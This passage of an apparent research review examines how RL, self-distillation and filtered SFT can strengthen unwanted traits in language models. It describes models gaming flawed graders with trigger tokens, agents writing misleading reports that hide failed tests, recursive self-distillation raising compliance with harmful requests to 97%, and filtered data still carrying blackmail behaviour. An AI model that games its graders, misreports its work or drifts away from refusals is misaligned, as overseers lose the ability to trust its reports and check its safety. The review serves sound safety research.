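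This comes to 51,200 rollouts. Reflection's RL run for Beam generated over 100 million, about 2,000 times as many. A run the size of the replication could still work for a behaviour with a 2% starting rate. If every prompt targeted the behaviour and a pass/fail grader scored it, about 880 of the 3,200 groups would contain a success even if the rate never rose. With a starting rate of 0.1%, only about 50 groups would.

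The replication succeeded on gpt-oss-20b. Trait scores rose in domains that Samyani and Jozdien left out of training, the gains carried over to alignment benchmarks, and the model became more resistant to harmful role instructions. The main findings therefore don't depend on OpenAI's private data, at least for this model.

Results were much weaker on Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest this may be because their synthetic data wasn't good enough to improve these models, or because newer models have less room to improve.

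Scores from before training can test the second explanation. If lack of room to improve is the cause, the two models should have started with high scores, and gains should be smallest on the traits where a model was already strongest. In OpenAI's results, however, the three traits with the highest baseline scores gained the most. But none of those baselines was above 0.54, so the results are weak evidence about a model that starts near the top of the scale.

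To find out whether the data were good enough, someone would have to train the same model again on better scenarios and keep everything else fixed, since starting scores can't show this. The published code and data make that possible. The scores within each group of 16 rollouts would also help, because if nearly all of them are the same, the scenarios or the criteria are not separating better answers from worse ones.

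The training settings are a third possible explanation. Samyani and Jozdien used the same learning rate and LoRA size in every run, and settings that suit one model may be too weak for another. In the refusal experiments with ThinkSafe, results differed far more between the LoRA and full fine-tuning studies than between the methods those studies compared. The clear success came on a model that OpenAI had trained, and that earlier training may also have made these traits easier to strengthen.

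### Measuring the pressures on a trait

To explain why a trait responds to training in one model but not in another, researchers need measurements from the training itself. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for this, Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD). TSD quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The researchers report verifying it empirically across RL pipelines and models.

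Most arguments about how RL changes a model's traits are qualitative, and the researchers want measurements to compare and test these arguments. Their main concern is misaligned traits. A developer who knows which training pressure makes such a trait more common can change that part of training instead of trying to suppress the trait afterwards. The same information would help developers make good traits more common.

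The covariance identity offers a simpler illustration of how one can separate such pressures. For a trait with rate p, it becomes

change in rate = p(1 − p) × (w̄₁ − w̄₀) / w̄,

where w̄₁ is the average weight of outputs with the trait, w̄₀ the average weight of those without it, and w̄ the average over all outputs. The first factor depends only on how common the trait is, and the rest on how much the grader favours it. When the weights are close together, the same difference in weight moves a trait at 50% about 13 times as far as a trait at 2%.

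When training mixes data from several sources, each source can make a behaviour more or less common. Suppose 5% of the coding agent's training prompts reward honesty, and reports that admit a failure score 0.5 higher on them. The other 95% are ordinary coding tasks, where such reports score 0.02 lower because the grader treats an admission as a sign of unfinished work. If admissions are equally common in both sources, then under a basic expected-reward objective the honesty data pushes their frequency up in proportion to 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the ordinary tasks push it down in proportion to 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. The ordinary tasks therefore cancel about three-quarters of the honesty data's effect. If the penalty were 0.03 instead of 0.02, training would make admissions rarer overall.

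A developer could estimate these differences from graded rollouts before training, and could compare admissions with other reports of the same length to check that the grader isn't just rewarding longer reports. This takes many rollouts because admissions are rare. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, measuring the average score of admissions to within about 0.02 takes roughly 900 admissions, or 45,000 rollouts if 2% of them contain an admission.

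## Experiments in which self-training strengthened the wrong behaviour

Reweighting makes a model produce more of whatever the grader accepts. When a good behaviour is rare, most of the outputs that a fairly accurate grader accepts can still be bad. A model that grades or teaches itself also has no fixed standard to keep it from drifting.

### Grader errors when 1% of outputs are good

Suppose the coding agent admits a failed test in 1% of its rollouts, and a grader accepts 90% of the admissions and 2% of the other reports. Out of 10,000 rollouts, the grader accepts 90 of the 100 admissions and 198 of the 9,900 other reports, so only 31% of the accepted reports are admissions. By the odds rule, the grader multiplies the odds of an admission by 0.90/0.02 = 45, from 1:99 to 45:99.

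| Grader | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Good share of accepted outputs | Rollouts per accepted good output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90% | 2% | 31% | 111 |
| Misses no good output | 100% | 2% | 34% | 100 |
| Stricter | 70% | 0.2% | 78% | 143 |
| Two independent checks | 81% | 0.04% | 95% | 123 |
| Two checks that share half their false acceptances | 81% | 1% | 45% | 123 |

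Having the grader recognise every admission barely helps. The stricter grader rejects almost a third of the admissions and so needs about 30% more rollouts, but it produces a much cleaner set.

A second check works well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, cites a finding that nine leading language model judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes. For the coding agent, pairing a judge that reads the report with a program that compares the report with the test log should therefore work better than using two judges.

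When the agent learns to match the reports that the original grader accepted, its admission rate rises from 1% to 31%, but misleading reports of the kind that pass the grader also rise, from 2% of all rollouts to 69%.

The effect of a second round of training depends on the kind of errors the grader makes. If it errs independently at random on each report, the second round multiplies the odds by 45 again and the admission rate reaches 95%. If it always accepts reports with certain features, it now accepts everything the agent writes. The agent's measured success rate is then 100%, but its actual admission rate stays at 31% through any further rounds. Reading 100 accepted reports by hand would reveal the problem, since a sample of that size estimates the share of good reports to within about nine percentage points.

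### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random errors mostly slow training down. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a grader that accepts good outputs at one fixed rate and bad outputs at another. With J for the first rate minus the second, the average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by

J / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the grader's scores. In their idealised model, training eventually removes the bad outputs whenever J is above zero, goes nowhere when J is zero, and removes the good outputs when J is negative. They saw the same turning point when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the scores.

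The original grader in the example has a J of 0.88. In the one-parameter model used earlier, its push towards a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time is 0.052, compared with 0.0995 for a perfect grader. The errors therefore reduce the initial speed by about half, whereas at a 50% rate they would reduce it by only 12%. Gupta and Joshi add that random errors can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty limits how far the model can change.

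Grading errors that depend on the content of an output can do much more harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, using graders with deliberate flaws. One grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect grader, 64.3% with the "Certainly" flaw and 0.6% with the "python" flaw.

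The difference comes from what the models wrote after each word. Models that learned to open with "Certainly" mostly went on to do the sum correctly, while those that learned to write "python" produced some code and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. The outcome depended mainly on how common a phrase was at the start and on whether outputs containing it were better or worse than average. Phrases that went with wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common and usually died out if they were rare.

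That last result may not carry over to rare good behaviours. The models in these experiments got about 20% of the sums right before training, so correct answers received plenty of reward, and training could reinforce them more than a rare trick. When only 1% of outputs are good, misleading reports can receive more total reward than honest ones, starting with the first batch.

A grader's initial error rate is also a poor predictor of how good the trained model will be. One grader accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, and another accepted them only if they also fell on one side of it. The one-sided grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it produced worse models, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

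Wrongly rejecting good outputs was less harmful than wrongly accepting bad ones. When a grader rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and still improved, but later. This favours strict graders, as long as the model still has some way to earn a reward.

Ordinary language model judges have similar flaws without anyone adding them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted them. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. When a weak judge scored medical answers against written criteria, the share of newly accepted criteria that it got wrong grew from 39% to 65% as training went on. A strong judge showed no such trend. The medical experiment is the closest case to judging honesty, and it suggests checking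 a judge repeatedly on the current model's outputs.

Egashira and colleagues tested a remedy during training, alternating the flawed grader with a perfect one. Using the perfect grader at every tenth step undid most of the damage from the milder flaws, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

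Another remedy is to train the judge to reject the tricks researchers have found. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, this training reduced wrongly accepted outputs from an average of 655 per run to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found tokens that got bad answers past the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time. Only seven of the surveyed studies tested any defence against such tricks during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

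### Progressive misalignment

On-policy self-distillation needs no grader, but if developers update the teacher along with the student, even a harmless context can gradually undo a model's refusals. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, demonstrated this in October 2026 with the following loop:

1. Take one of 20 harmful requests, to which the original model gives a refusal or another safe answer.
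2. Add a short cue, such as "Excellent". In the on-policy version, the model answers first and the teacher then sees the cue as feedback on that answer. In the off-policy version, the cue comes before the answer, and the model writes the answer with the cue in view.
3. Update the model so that its token probabilities without the cue move towards those with the cue.
4. Use the updated model as both student and teacher for the next request.

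The other cues were "I like Owls" and, as a control, "Do not help with my request". None of the three made the original models more compliant when added to a prompt.

After training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests that did not include the training prompts. Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. With on-policy training, the same cue raised compliance to about 50%, and the remark about owls raised Qwen's to 73%. The control cue lowered compliance or left it roughly unchanged.

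The drift took few updates. Qwen reached 97% after 120 updates (six passes through the 20 prompts), while the on-policy run with "Excellent" took 1,000. These figures are close to each run's peak because the researchers chose the checkpoint that scored highest for harmfulness on a separate set of questions, excluding checkpoints that had begun to produce broken text.

The effect does not depend on a fixed phrase. In another experiment, a second model played an enthusiastic or practical user who gave only positive feedback and accepted refusals. Compliance rose from 31% to as much as 55% with on-policy training and 64% with off-policy training. In on-policy training, however, the simulated user praised whatever the model wrote, including its compliance once it began to comply.

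Training on harmless prompts alone can also cause misalignment. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause it, but the researchers found others that did by using answers from an already misaligned model to estimate which prompts would push the student towards compliance. Training only on those prompts raised compliance to between 53% and 83%. This shows what is possible in a bad case, but it is little evidence of how often it would happen by accident.

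Larger models drifted further. Compliance rose by 64 percentage points for Qwen3 32B but fell for Qwen3 0.6B. The misaligned 14B models scored about the same as before on school mathematics and instruction following, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the misalignment.

### Frozen and updated teachers

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran two ablations on the off-policy version with "Excellent", and the model did not drift in either. In the first, they ran plain SFT on the 20 safe answers that the original model had written with the cue, and compliance fell slightly. In the second, they kept self-distillation but froze the teacher at the original model, and compliance did not rise.

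The odds rule may explain why updating the teacher matters. A frozen teacher gives the student a fixed target, the original model's behaviour with the cue. If the cue multiplies the odds of some opening by 1.1, training stops once the student matches that increase. With an updated teacher, each round starts from the result of the last. If the factor stayed at 1.1, fifty full rounds would multiply the odds by about 117, enough to raise an opening's probability from 0.1% to 10.5%.

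Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that small shifts build up in roughly this way. Their evidence is that the trained models differed most from the original in the first few tokens of an answer, where refusals usually begin. But this does not explain why the models became more compliant. The cues initially left compliance unchanged or lowered it, so repeating that effect should have produced more refusals. The effect of a cue must therefore change as the model changes, and nobody has yet explained how.

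The frozen-teacher test also changed two things at once. The teacher stayed fixed, and the student kept training on the same 20 answers instead of new text from a partly changed model. It is therefore unclear which change prevented the drift, and the researchers did not repeat the test with on-policy rollouts. The OPSA refusal experiments partly address this, because training with a frozen teacher and fresh rollouts made five models refuse more harmful requests. However, their teacher was explicitly instructed to refuse, and that instruction is more like the control cue here than like "Excellent".

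Freezing the teacher is therefore the best-supported precaution, but it limits what training can achieve. If the instruction "report every failing test" makes the original coding agent admit failures 90% of the time, a frozen teacher trains the student towards 90% and no further. A teacher that follows the student with a delay would slow any drift, but the student's target would still move, and these experiments did not test whether the delay prevents the problem.

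Choosing safer training prompts was unreliable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on the 20 harmless prompts that their method rated least likely to cause misalignment. Qwen became slightly less compliant with harmful requests, but Phi-4's compliance rose from 26% to 47% with on-policy training and to 55% with off-policy training. A developer who updates the teacher therefore needs to test refusals on held-out prompts throughout training. For the coding agent, the same precaution would mean testing other forms of honesty and safety as well as the admission rate.

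### A model that chooses its own reward

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (October 2026) let a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, decide its own reward during GRPO training. The 2,400 training prompts were mostly questions about the model itself, such as its welfare or the risks of AI, along with moral dilemmas. After each answer, the program asked the model for a reward from 0 to 9, gave it no criteria, and used the number in the update.

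In 30 runs, the question included a statement that the model was in training and could use this chance to shape itself. In another 30, the question was only what reward the model would give its response. The program rewarded the rating itself only for containing a valid number, so training did not directly encourage high ratings.

All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they all ended somewhat differently. The original model had always identified itself as Qwen and denied having feelings. After training, some models called themselves Llama-3 or the Guardian Angel of China. Some claimed human-like feelings and others professed love for the universe. One became a Party loyalist, another wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one learned to praise its own answer as a complete draft worth "a full Band 10/10".

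A likely reason is that every update changes both the model that answers and the model that grades, so small chance differences in early rollouts can alter what the model later rates highly. The original model's ratings also provided little training signal. In a sample of 248 replies to the simpler question, 71 gave a single number, and that number was 9 in 42 of them.

Zhong calls this mostly a toy project and did not ablate most design choices, so although the transcripts differ clearly between runs, the experiment doesn't show which part of the design caused the differences. Many of the trained models also answered "Yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims to be conscious poor evidence even of a consistent persona. Because the model had no criteria, the results are weak evidence about a model that grades its own reports against a precise rule.

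Self-grading can also fail on problems with definite answers. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes how a model that is confidently wrong can give its own mistake a high reward and so reinforce it. A common form of self-grading treats the most frequent answer in a group as correct. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which the share of accurate rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising.

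Majority voting would be especially bad for a rare good behaviour. At the start of one mathematics run, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers differed from each other and seldom matched a wrong majority. The coding agent, however, either admits the failure or does not, so all reports without an admission would count as the same answer. At a 2% admission rate, they would almost always be the majority in a group of 16, and training would penalise the few honest reports.

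External checks help in mathematics, even when they cover only some of the data. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which correct answers for a carefully chosen 20% of the problems prevented a collapse, while correct answers for a random 20% did not. In another experiment, training with a formal proof check on the majority answer gave almost the same average accuracy as training on the true answers, 35.40% compared with 35.56% for one model.

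*Co-RL* (Li, 2026) instead trains several separate models on rewards from one another. Using different model families and sizes reduced shared errors and made collapse less likely. Average scores on seven text benchmarks rose by 3.0% to 8.6%. Peer rewards could not replace an external check for the coding agent if the other models also usually left out failed tests. Neither external checks nor peer rewards have been tested yet on the open-ended questions in Zhong's experiment.

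### Why filtered data can still carry a trait

Even if a grader recognises every bad output, the outputs it keeps can pass on the trait it was meant to remove. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traced most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour to its initial training and SFT, and little to RL. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reported that filtering the SFT data, an obvious remedy for unwanted behaviour, often works surprisingly poorly.

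The researchers considered seven hypotheses. Several of them also apply to a developer who keeps only a model's good outputs:

- Mild forms of the trait get past the filter and generalise to stronger forms. A report that says "the main tests pass" might be one for the coding agent.
- The remaining outputs still fit a persona that has the trait, and the model adopts the whole persona.
- The outputs carry the trait through patterns unrelated to their meaning, an effect called subliminal learning.
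- The remaining data do not settle what the model should do in the relevant situation, so it falls back on its earlier training.

To separate these, Google DeepMind trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and varied the source of the answers. They measured three traits: doubting that the year is 2026, blackmail in a contrived scenario, and negative emotion when a user keeps saying the model is wrong.

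Blackmail and confusion about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's own training data. Since the prompts were the same, these traits must have come from the answers. Negative emotion, however, fell with the new prompts regardless of which model had answered them.

The most important comparison was between replacing answers and deleting them. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date and 540 had one that involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to the first group with Olmo's removed the confusion about dates, and doing the same for the second group removed the blackmail. Deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect on either trait. Google DeepMind suggest that the model still learned the traits from related behaviour in the remaining answers.

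These results count against subliminal learning as the main cause. That effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. The traits also transferred unevenly, since the students were less confused about dates than their teachers but blackmailed more. The experiments did not settle whether personas or mild forms of the traits explain the rest. They were preliminary, and the researchers chose the groups of prompts by guesswork.

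If the model never produces a good output for a prompt, rejection sampling drops that prompt from the training data, which resembles deletion. If the model does produce one, the kept output works more like a replacement, though it may carry the model's other traits because the same model wrote it. This suggests that developers should find good answers to difficult prompts, for instance by sampling with an added instruction, instead of leaving those prompts out. In the honeypot experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, responses sampled with added instructions worked much better than filtered ordinary responses, which fits this advice.

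Filtering sometimes works. Gupta and Joshi describe six models trained on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which exploited the grader. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning. Filtering the solutions by whether they had really succeeded, rather than by the flawed grader's score, removed the inherited cheating. In that case, a reliable check could identify the bad examples directly. Traits such as overconfidence may be present to some degree in almost every answer, so a developer can find out whether a filter has worked only by training on the filtered data and testing the model on new prompts.
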